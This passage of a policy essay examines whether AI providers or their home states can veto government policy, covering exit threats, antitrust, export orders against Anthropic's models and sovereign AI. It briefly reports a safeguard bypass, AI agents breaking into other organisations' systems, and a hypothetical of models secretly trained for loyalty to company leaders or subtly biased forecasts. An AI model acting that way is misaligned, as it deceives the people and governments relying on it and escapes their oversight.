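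If the law cost a provider only £200 million, a threat to leave would normally be a bluff, even if the provider had no rival, because it would give up £500 million to save £200 million. But if two similar countries were waiting to copy the law, accepting it could cost the provider £600 million across all three, and it might leave the first to deter the other two from copying it.

A company can also withhold a single product. Doing so might cost the company only £20 million, so the threat is easy to believe. But if the country would lose only £50 million, it has little reason to give up a law worth £1 billion.

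### Could providers walk out together?

If both providers in the example left at once, customers would have no alternative and the government would probably give way. But agreeing to leave together would be legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, including group boycotts, as ProMarket points out. The European Union can fine cartel members up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

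Antitrust law may deter AI providers from jointly refusing to serve a government, but it is too slow to end a refusal once it has begun. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to pay, agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in after about two weeks. The Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal in 1990, when the lawyers had already been earning the higher fees for years.

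AI companies have already faced a version of this problem. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down AI development together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the alleged agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

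The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. If rivals can't get permission to slow down for safety, they are unlikely to get it to boycott a country. However, a lawsuit doesn't establish that an agreement is illegal, and an article in Lawfare describes an agreed pause as a hard case. Courts condemn price fixing automatically but weigh the benefits of most other agreements against their harms.

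Providers could withdraw together without agreeing to anything. If their lawyers all read a new law the same way, each provider may decide separately that the country is too risky. The Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that companies in a concentrated market do not break the law merely by taking account of one another's likely behaviour. Providers can also make their intentions public. Lawfare reports that one leading developer has said it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals "also did so in a verifiable manner". But public statements carry a risk. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers built their complaint from such statements.

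This kind of shared caution could leave a country without the best models for a while, but it would be hard to sustain because the first company to return could win the others' customers. If no company returned, the government would have fairly good evidence that the law was too expensive to obey.

### What a provider would leave behind

Data centres can't move. Suppose a company has spent £4 billion on one that earns £600 million a year after running costs, and a new law cuts this to £400 million. The company will keep the data centre open, because closing it wouldn't recover the £4 billion. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon, writing about mines and oil fields, called this an "obsolescing bargain". A foreign investor can demand good terms before it builds, but has less bargaining power afterwards.

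A company that has already built a data centre can still put the next one elsewhere. If it requires a return of 12 per cent, it will not build again in a country where it expects to earn 10. It also faces this choice more often than a mining company does, because chips account for much of the cost of an AI data centre and are replaced after a few years. The company can install the new chips in another country, or even ship the old ones there. The government's advantage after the data centre is built may therefore last about five years, rather than the thirty-year life of the building.

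AI providers also need revenue, electricity, permits and new chips, all of which governments can affect. Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year. They suggest that states could restrict companies' access to chips or require them to use government-controlled data centres.

In March 2026, Takshashila Institution's *Sooner or Later, Anthropic is Likely to Fall in Line* predicted that Anthropic would make peace with the Pentagon because it could not afford to lose such a lucrative customer. In early December, Anthropic was still in court and had not dropped its two limits. The contract was small for Anthropic, and the prediction overestimated how much the company needed it.

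Most governments also control only some of what a provider needs. A small country with no chip industry and few data centres may have nothing to withhold except the money its residents and businesses pay the provider. A planning authority that refused a company a permit because the company had opposed a law would probably lose in court.

### Threats that anger voters

A public threat can make a law more popular. In the example without a rival, the government gave up a law worth £1 billion to avoid a loss of £1.6 billion. If voters' anger at the threat made backing down worse for the government by the equivalent of £800 million, it would do better to pass the law. A minister who backs down after a public ultimatum also encourages other companies to issue their own.

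A company can avoid this by warning ministers privately, or by giving no warning and blaming a delayed launch on "regulatory uncertainty". It may not need to do either. The minister in the opening example shelved her bill before any company knew about it. The threats that reach the newspapers may therefore be the least effective, so we can't infer much about the others from their poor record.

### OpenAI and the European Union, 2023

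On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman told journalists in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" if it couldn't (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He worried that the law might classify models such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which would bring extra safety requirements.

Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, replied that she and her colleagues would not let themselves be "blackmailed". OpenAI probably never intended to leave a market of more than 500 million customers to Google, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees EU exit an option* (2023). Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI "of course" had "no plans to leave", as DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* reports.

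OpenAI did largely avoid the high-risk label. The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a product built on one counts as high-risk only in certain uses, such as choosing whom to hire. But Altman's threat to leave probably wasn't the reason, and ordinary lobbying explains the outcome better. The Parliament's committees had voted for separate rules on 11 May, about two weeks before he spoke, and OpenAI had been arguing for some time that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk. Later that year, France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the rules further, partly to protect European developers.

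### OpenAI and California, 2025

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a new kind of for-profit company. Because OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state stood in the way, and that $19 billion of funding was at risk. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*.

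Leaving California might not have helped OpenAI. The state's law on charities also covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California, according to the agreement OpenAI eventually signed with the California Attorney General (2025). OpenAI would also have had to persuade its researchers to move.

In that agreement, dated 27 October, the attorney general promised not to object to the restructuring. OpenAI said it would:

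- keep its headquarters in California
- give the state at least 21 days' written notice before moving them
- keep its nonprofit in control of the new company
- let a safety committee of the nonprofit's board stop the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it

OpenAI's promise to stay in California is weak because it is subject to the directors' duties and the nonprofit's mission, but it seems to have mattered. Altman had assured the attorney general, Rob Bonta, that OpenAI would stay and grow in the state, and this helped it win approval, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*.

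If so, the possibility of leaving gave OpenAI something to offer. We don't know what conditions Bonta would have demanded from a company that could not leave, so California may have asked for less than it otherwise would have. But there is no sign that the state gave up a policy it would otherwise have carried out.

### Products that reached Europe late

AI companies have withheld products from Europe more often than they have threatened to leave it.

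| Product | Launch in the United States | Launch in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU users, as did that of the April 2025 version |

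Most of these delays lasted less than a year, and at least one ended with the company changing its product. After talks with Ireland's privacy regulator, Google gave users more information and more control over their data, then launched Bard in the EU. Apple blamed its delays on the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to open parts of their products to competitors. The European Commission kept the rules and in March 2025 told Apple in detail how to make iPhones work better with other companies' devices.

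The delays may have had a more gradual influence, because they gave people who thought Europe was over-regulated a concrete example. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules by up to 16 months and making it easier to train AI on personal data. But dozens of large European companies had asked for a pause that summer, the technical standards companies needed were late, and the American government was hostile to EU technology rules. Nobody has shown that the Commission would have acted differently if Apple and Meta had launched everything on time.

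### Courts and investigators

A threat to withdraw is of little use against an official who wants the company to leave. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they had hidden the dangers of ChatGPT. The state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, so 100,000 violations could bring a penalty of $1 billion (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). A federal judge has since returned the case to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

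On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), it would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and from letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT. The motion also targets ChatGPT's use of first-person language and the ways it prolongs conversations. Uthmeier relied partly on incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. He also cited the company's own calls for a slowdown, arguing that its leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

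If the court grants Florida's motion, OpenAI could change ChatGPT everywhere, make a separate version for Florida, or stop offering some services there, according to Scribner's *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (2026). Scribner adds that companies can challenge state restrictions in court and that federal law could override some of them. The request to stop new models seems especially vulnerable because OpenAI develops them mostly in California and sells them worldwide. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as undecided.

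California may create a clearer power of this kind. In October Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. The order could cover the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*). OpenAI made its own recommendations to Newsom but did not support such orders.

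Governments can also investigate a company. In a separate criminal investigation, Florida demanded lists of OpenAI's managers and of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Investigations can embarrass a company and take up its executives' time long before they prove anything. That makes them easy to abuse, so courts may intervene if officials use one to punish a company for its opinions.

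None of these powers would help much if a provider had just switched off a benefits agency's model, because injunctions and investigations mainly stop a company from doing something, and the agency would need someone to make the provider continue the service.

### Making a company supply

Some governments can order companies to supply them in an emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the US president require a company to put orders for national defence ahead of its other work. Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, but nobody has tested whether the Act could make a developer remove a model's limits. The Act fits best when the government wants more of something the company already sells, and a retrained model is arguably a new product.

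US presidents can't simply take over a business either. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. In Britain, ministers can make emergency regulations that requisition property, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does.

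A legislature could instead create a lasting duty to supply. Since 1938, American companies that carry natural gas between states have needed a regulator's permission to abandon a service. A similar rule for AI could stop a provider from leaving a hospital or a tax office until a replacement was in place. But in 1920 the Supreme Court held that Louisiana could not force a company to keep running a railway at a loss, so the government might have to guarantee the provider a reasonable price. Companies might also avoid public contracts they could not easily leave.

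Competition law helps less, at least in the United States, where companies can usually choose their customers. The major model providers reserve the right to cut off software developers who compete with them, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*. It suggests nondiscrimination rules could reduce this problem but says Congress is unlikely to pass any.

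Public ownership would remove the private company's ability to refuse, but it would be expensive and might not work. A government that nationalised a data centre would have to compensate the owner and would get chips that soon go out of date. If it bought a whole developer, many of the researchers could leave for a competitor. A government could more cheaply fund a public model, as Switzerland did with Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, but it would still be useful to an agency that otherwise had no model.

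### What a government can buy in advance

A government can do more to weaken a threat before a provider makes it than afterwards. The benefits agency in the earlier example would lose £63 million over nine months if its provider left suddenly, but only £2 million if it had a tested second model on standby. If the standby cost £3 million a year to maintain, it would pay for itself if the chance of a sudden withdrawal was at least 5 per cent a year. It could be worth buying at a lower chance too, because a provider has less reason to threaten an agency that can replace it.

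Most of that cost would come from repeating the tests, approvals and training for a system that staff seldom use. Splitting the work between two suppliers on different clouds would keep both in regular use, but the agency might lose a bulk discount.

An agency can switch providers faster if its systems are portable. It can keep its own copies of its data, its instructions to the model and the test cases it uses to check the results, and have its software built to work with different models. But it may then have to avoid useful features that only one provider offers. The EU's Data Act already gives cloud customers the right to move their data to another provider, and from January 2027 it bans fees for switching. These rules make it easier for customers to switch, but they don't prevent a provider from withdrawing its service.

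An agency could also pay to install a copy of the model on computers it controls, as the Pentagon did with Claude. It would then have to protect the copy from theft.

Guaranteed notice is the simplest remedy. If the agency could test a replacement while the old model was still running, six months' notice would reduce its loss from £63 million to £21 million. Three weeks' notice, which OpenAI promised California before moving its headquarters, would save only about £5 million. Providers would probably charge more for a long notice period, and in a serious dispute they might rather pay damages than honour it.

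Safety complicates any guarantee of service. Anthropic told Newsom that every leading AI company should be able to shut down its models quickly, and it supported narrower controls, such as cutting off a single customer. A company could use these controls to stop a dangerous model, but also to pressure a government. A contract that allowed immediate shutdown for safety reasons would give a provider an obvious excuse to leave without notice. The agency could ask for the right to fall back on an older version of the model, and for an independent evaluator to check the provider's reasons within a few days.

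## Who holds the power over a foreign government, the provider or its home state?

A promise of six months' notice protects a foreign government less, because the provider's home state can order the provider to break it. A foreign government also has less leverage over the company. It can fine a local subsidiary, seize a data centre on its own soil or stop buying, but most leading developers keep their staff and their models' trained parameters in the United States, where another country's emergency powers don't apply. If a contract with a Portuguese hospital requires something that American law forbids, the company will probably break the contract, because its executives could go to prison for breaking the law.

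A provider usually wants to keep its customers, but its home state may want to cut one of them off over a tax, a war or a court case that has nothing to do with AI.

### Control over the hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can use its position in the world economy against other states. Money, goods and information cross borders through networks in which a few hubs have most of the connections. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect", named after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell). It can also cut others off from the network (the "chokepoint effect").

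The state needs suitable institutions at home as well as authority over the hub. The United States and its allies could make the hub for international bank messaging both hand over information and disconnect other countries. American officials could also get data from internet companies, but they had no institutions for making those companies shut other countries out.

A foreign ministry that uses an American model is exposed to both effects. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach the American authorities without France's consent. Some AI providers also record what customers ask. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company stores Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. The rest of the statement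 is about a chokepoint, the directive to suspend access.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations that protect computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

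The government and the company disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

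In a letter received on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept running.

Customers who used the models through other companies' clouds also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic as the supplier. *Sovereign by necessity* describes businesses whose work stopped mid-task and who usually had no claim under their contracts. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it. If the benefits agency in the earlier example had relied on the model and waited for access to be restored, 18 days without it would have cost about £4 million.

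On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power.

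On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). No export order required this limit. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for it, and objects to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The Commerce Department approved a wider release after more testing, as Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reports, and the public launch followed on 9 July.

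### Whose veto was it?

In June the American government had the final say over the companies. Anthropic complied within hours with an order it thought unjustified, and two weeks later OpenAI complied with a request. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* treats it as settled that the government will decide which models are too dangerous. But the companies had some power too. Rozenshtein noted that the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

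The order was not a structural veto over any foreign government, because none gave up a policy. Several French politicians called it a "kill switch" against Europe, but Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the evidence doesn't support this. The US government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans. In his view, officials singled out foreigners because export law was the strongest tool they could use immediately.

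The export controls may not have been lawful. Washington had never used such controls to restrict access to a running model, and it had not usually treated foreigners' use of American online software as an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt never receives the model's code or parameters. A customer sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

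Christakis's explanation is not very reassuring for foreign customers. If he is right, American officials could quickly cut off foreigners but had no obvious way to do the same to Americans. Americans lost the models mainly because Anthropic could not tell who its users were. A company that checked nationality could obey the next order by excluding only foreigners, and officials would hear fewer complaints from American voters. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) suggests that different countries could receive different versions of the same American systems.

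### Canada drops a tax on technology companies

A home state can defend its technology companies with trade threats, without withholding AI. In 2024 Canada introduced a 3 per cent tax on large companies' revenue from digital services to Canadian users, backdated to 2022. American companies expected to owe about US$2 billion in the first payment, due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Donald Trump broke off trade talks and threatened new tariffs. Two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax.

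The timing strongly suggests that Canada dropped the tax because of American pressure. Canadian business groups had lobbied against it for years, yet in mid-June the finance minister was still saying it would go ahead. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. Britain, which sends about a sixth, kept its own 2 per cent digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with Trump that May.

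Fear of losing investment or services explains much less. The tax applied to revenue from Canadian users, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its offices. Google had responded in 2024 by adding a 2.5 per cent surcharge to advertisements shown in Canada, which suggests it intended to stay.

This comes close to a structural veto, but one held by the United States. The tax was already law, and Canada gave it up because it depended on American customers for its steel, cars and timber. The government might have dropped the tax anyway, since the prime minister, Mark Carney, said he had expected to concede it in a final trade deal. But Canada would have had little need for that deal if it had exported less to the United States. The concession brought the Americans back to the talks, though Trump still raised tariffs on some Canadian goods on 1 August.

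Technology companies did contribute to the result, because American trade groups had long pressed Washington to act against the tax. Their lobbying helped persuade Washington to use Canada's dependence on American trade against it. Späth and Molinero Junior warn that as the American state comes to rely on a few companies' systems, its behaviour towards allies may depend more on what those companies want.

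### Europe delays part of its AI Act

The EU's retreat is harder to explain. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries that regulated American technology companies, measures that would have hurt Europe's own AI plans. But the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion less than two weeks later, so the threat did not stop it from acting against American companies in general.

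The EU's choice of which AI Act rules to postpone suggests that Washington was not the main cause of the delay. If it had been, we would expect the EU to have first delayed the duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google. American companies and officials had criticised those duties most. The duties still began in August 2025 as planned, and the postponement left them in force. The delayed rules fall heavily on companies that build or use AI in particular products, many of them European.

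European companies' lobbying for a pause fits the choice better, and several member states supported it. The Commission presented its wider package of digital reforms as a way to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, so worries about investment probably mattered too. Waiting also made practical sense because the technical standards were late and some member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

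Fear of losing access to models is the weakest explanation. The Commission proposed the delay almost seven months before the June 2026 order, and the high-risk rules would not have stopped a developer from offering a chatbot in Europe. The companies that had held back products by choice mostly blamed privacy and competition law. The evidence suggests the EU might well have postponed these rules even without American pressure, so it doesn't show that either the providers or their home state held a veto.

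### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's investigations of American and Israeli nationals. Under the order, an American company that provided services to Khan risked prosecution. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

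Who disconnected Khan is still disputed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped providing services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, which leaves open whether the company or the court made the decision. The answer makes little difference to the prosecutor. If the court removed his account to avoid endangering everyone else's, it was reacting to what it expected Microsoft's home state to do.

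Companies can apply sanctions more broadly than an order requires. The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, in August 2025, and he told *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. A company that earns a few euros a month from a customer has little reason to pay lawyers to check whether it can legally keep serving him.

US sanctions disrupted the International Criminal Court's work but did not give the US a veto over its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, which the court did not withdraw. Microsoft lost some trust because of the sanctions. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

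### What a country can build, and what it still has to import

A country can reduce its exposure by training its own models, but most cannot afford to keep up with the leaders. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the final training run for a frontier model has become about 3.5 times more expensive each year since 2020. Older capabilities get cheaper just as quickly. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million in 2026.

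Running someone else's model domestically is also cheaper than training one, and it protects against the sort of order Anthropic received. Local services from commercial suppliers can cost 10 to 30 per cent more, according to a McKinsey estimate in The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable*.

| Option | Rough cost | What the country still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus the computers | Imported chips and a small pool of researchers |
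| Build a cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3–5 billion, and as much as 180 megawatts of power | Imported chips, with replacements every few years |
| Run open-weight models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips and developers' future releases |
| Adapt an open-weight model to a national language | Under $10 million | The original developer's next version |
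| Buy local commercial AI | 10–30% more | The supplier's own cloud and chips |

Ten countries that shared a $4 billion cluster would pay $400 million each. Europe already has a jointly funded supercomputer, JUPITER, which the EU and Germany paid for. It cost about €500 million and has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU also plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, but a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. A shared cluster would also need rules for who uses it in an emergency, because all ten countries would want it at once if they lost their American models on the same evening.

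Governments with much smaller budgets can afford open-weight models. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, the parameters would take up about 1,400 gigabytes, which is too much for one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips but would fit on two. A ministry with thousands of staff would need many more servers, but even a small country could afford to keep a working copy.

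Kimi K3 would be good enough for most office work but less so for defending computer networks. British and American government testers had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, reports that China also wants to restrict foreign access to its AI models. American officials have suggested limits on the use of Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Neither government could erase a copy that another country had already downloaded. *Sovereign by necessity* therefore advises governments to keep lawfully obtained copies and the computers to run them, rather than assume they can download a model when they need it.

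Those computers still contain foreign chips. American export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so Washington can restrict sales from Taiwan too. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as one condition of American support for a huge data-centre campus.

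But a cut in chip supplies, unlike the June order, would hurt slowly. A country with its own data centre would fall behind, but it would have time to negotiate or find another supplier, and perhaps to wait for an American election.

### Bargaining together

A large home state can coerce small countries one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten countries each have a digital tax that costs American companies $200 million a year. Cutting off one country would cost those companies $500 million a year in lost sales, so it wouldn't be worth it just to remove that country's tax. But if the cutoff frightened the other nine into dropping their taxes, the companies would save $1.8 billion a year.

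The ten countries could agree to keep their taxes and to stop buying from American providers if Washington cut off any one of them. A cut-off would then cost the companies $5 billion a year in sales, while the most they could save in tax is $2 billion. But the agreement would be hard to keep, because nine countries would have to give up services they rely on for the sake of the tenth, and Washington could offer an exemption to any country that left the group.

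A 2023 law allows the EU to do something similar, responding to economic coercion of a member state by restricting trade in services, access to public contracts and some intellectual property rights. Using it requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The EU did not use the law in its disputes with Trump in 2025, partly because members that exported a lot to the United States feared retaliation.

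The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea also control suppliers that the American AI industry needs: ASML, TSMC and the leading makers of fast memory. If they acted together, they could stop American companies from expanding their data centres. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. A chip embargo would also take effect too slowly to counter a sudden cut-off.

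Allies could more easily bargain for guarantees while relations are good. They could ask Washington to publish its criteria for export orders, give advance notice of them, and exempt hospitals and other essential services. The American government could still break such a promise, as it can break a trade agreement. The history of satellite navigation suggests that allies would build alternatives anyway. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe spent billions of euros on its own system, Galileo.

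## Would more capable AI strengthen the providers' hand?

If a benefits agency lost its AI model today, it could put its caseworkers back on the claims. Several writers argue that this kind of fallback will disappear as AI improves, and that the companies controlling the best systems will gain power over governments as a result. Their argument combines four premises:

1. AI takes over most of the work that people now do for pay.
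2. Governments come to rely on AI providers for tax revenue and for running the state.
3. Workers and voters lose the leverage they had because others needed their work.
4. One provider gets so far ahead that no rival could replace it.

A provider could gain a veto without mass automation if a government relied on it and no rival could replace it. But a country that had automated most of its work would lose far more if the provider withdrew.

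### Slow dependence and seizures of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that societies serve their people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states can't run without them. A government that needs skilled workers, for example, has a reason to build schools. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. This can happen without anyone planning it, as each company or ministry picks the cheaper or faster option.

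*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Governments that rely on oil money instead of taxing their citizens' work often neglect those citizens, and Drago and Laine expect AI to create the same incentive, though they don't think the outcome is inevitable. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a similar future as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome.

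In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought distinguishes economic forces like these from deliberate power grabs. In one of her examples of a power grab, a company secretly trains its models to be loyal to its leaders, the models pass this loyalty on to their successors, and the army eventually installs those successors. A company that could stage a coup would not need a veto. Unlike a coup of this kind, a veto would not require autonomous weapons, since a country without them could still rely on a single provider to run its tax office.

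The two can overlap, though. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, a US president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council, on which one of the companies holds three of the nine seats, forecasts economic collapse, and the president's proposal "dies quietly". The council's AI systems are subtly biased in the company's favour. If the forecasts are wrong, what looks like a structural veto is more like a bluff that nobody can check.

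### How much work could AI take over?

Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century, despite much automation. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. AI may be different because it could do the new tasks as well.

Forecasts of when this might happen are very unreliable. In a survey that Hadshar cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but gave the same chance of automating every human occupation only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the answers should not be 69 years apart. The researchers also answered before the advances of 2026 and might give earlier dates now.

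Rising wages wouldn't refute the argument. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Some workers could even gain leverage for a time. If AI runs everything at a port except crane repairs, a few mechanics can close the port by striking. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a war or a chip shortage could disrupt.

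Even if AI does most of the work, the providers may not get most of the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) says there is a good chance that a few companies will, but calls this a hard economic question. If AI replaced work that costs employers £100 billion a year, and cost £10 billion a year to run, a monopoly provider could charge almost £100 billion. If several providers competed, the price might fall towards £10 billion, and most of the savings would go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers.

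### A state that lives on AI profits

Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. If a finance minister got 30 per cent of her budget from two AI companies, she would worry about any bill that might make them leave.

But oil money doesn't always make governments neglect their people. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. They also compare two autocracies with similar resource income per person. By 2010 early childhood deaths had fallen to 9 per thousand births in Oman but only to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

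Most governments would lose income tax as people lost their jobs and would have few AI profits to tax instead, because the leading providers are American or Chinese. They could tax the sale of AI to their residents, but Canada's experience suggests that the US government might object. The United States is therefore the democracy most likely to depend on taxes from the providers. Even there, a tax that exempts reinvested profits, as in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, would give the companies less reason to cut investment.

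Voters could come to depend on AI profits too. Suppose a government replaces lost wages by paying every adult £10,000 a year from a tax on AI profits. A safety law that reduced those profits by 5 per cent would cost each adult £500 a year, and many might therefore oppose it. The providers would then have something like platform power, even over people who disliked their products.

### An agency with no caseworkers

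Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over. An agency might stop training caseworkers years before a model can do the whole job.

In the earlier example, the benefits agency lost £63 million over nine months because its caseworkers could cover only 30 per cent of the model's work. If it had so few caseworkers left that they could cover only 5 per cent, it would lose £85.5 million.

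But better AI could also make the model easier to replace by doing much of the rewriting and testing that a switch requires. If this cut the switch from nine months to two, the agency would lose only £19 million, even with almost no caseworkers. Officials would still have to approve the new model, and AI may not speed up approval much.

### People who can't strike can still vote

In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar described labour as a "nonseizable" good. A government can lock workers up, but it can't take their labour and sell it. In the 1930s American car workers used the leverage this gave them to make their employers accept a law protecting unions. A government that confronted AI providers in a heavily automated economy would have fewer allies with this leverage. The providers' own researchers would also lose influence if AI could do their jobs, because their employers could manage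 without them if they resigned.

Automation can also help a government resist a supplier. Saskatchewan could have held out longer against its doctors if AI had been able to run its clinics, but it would then have depended on whoever supplied the AI.

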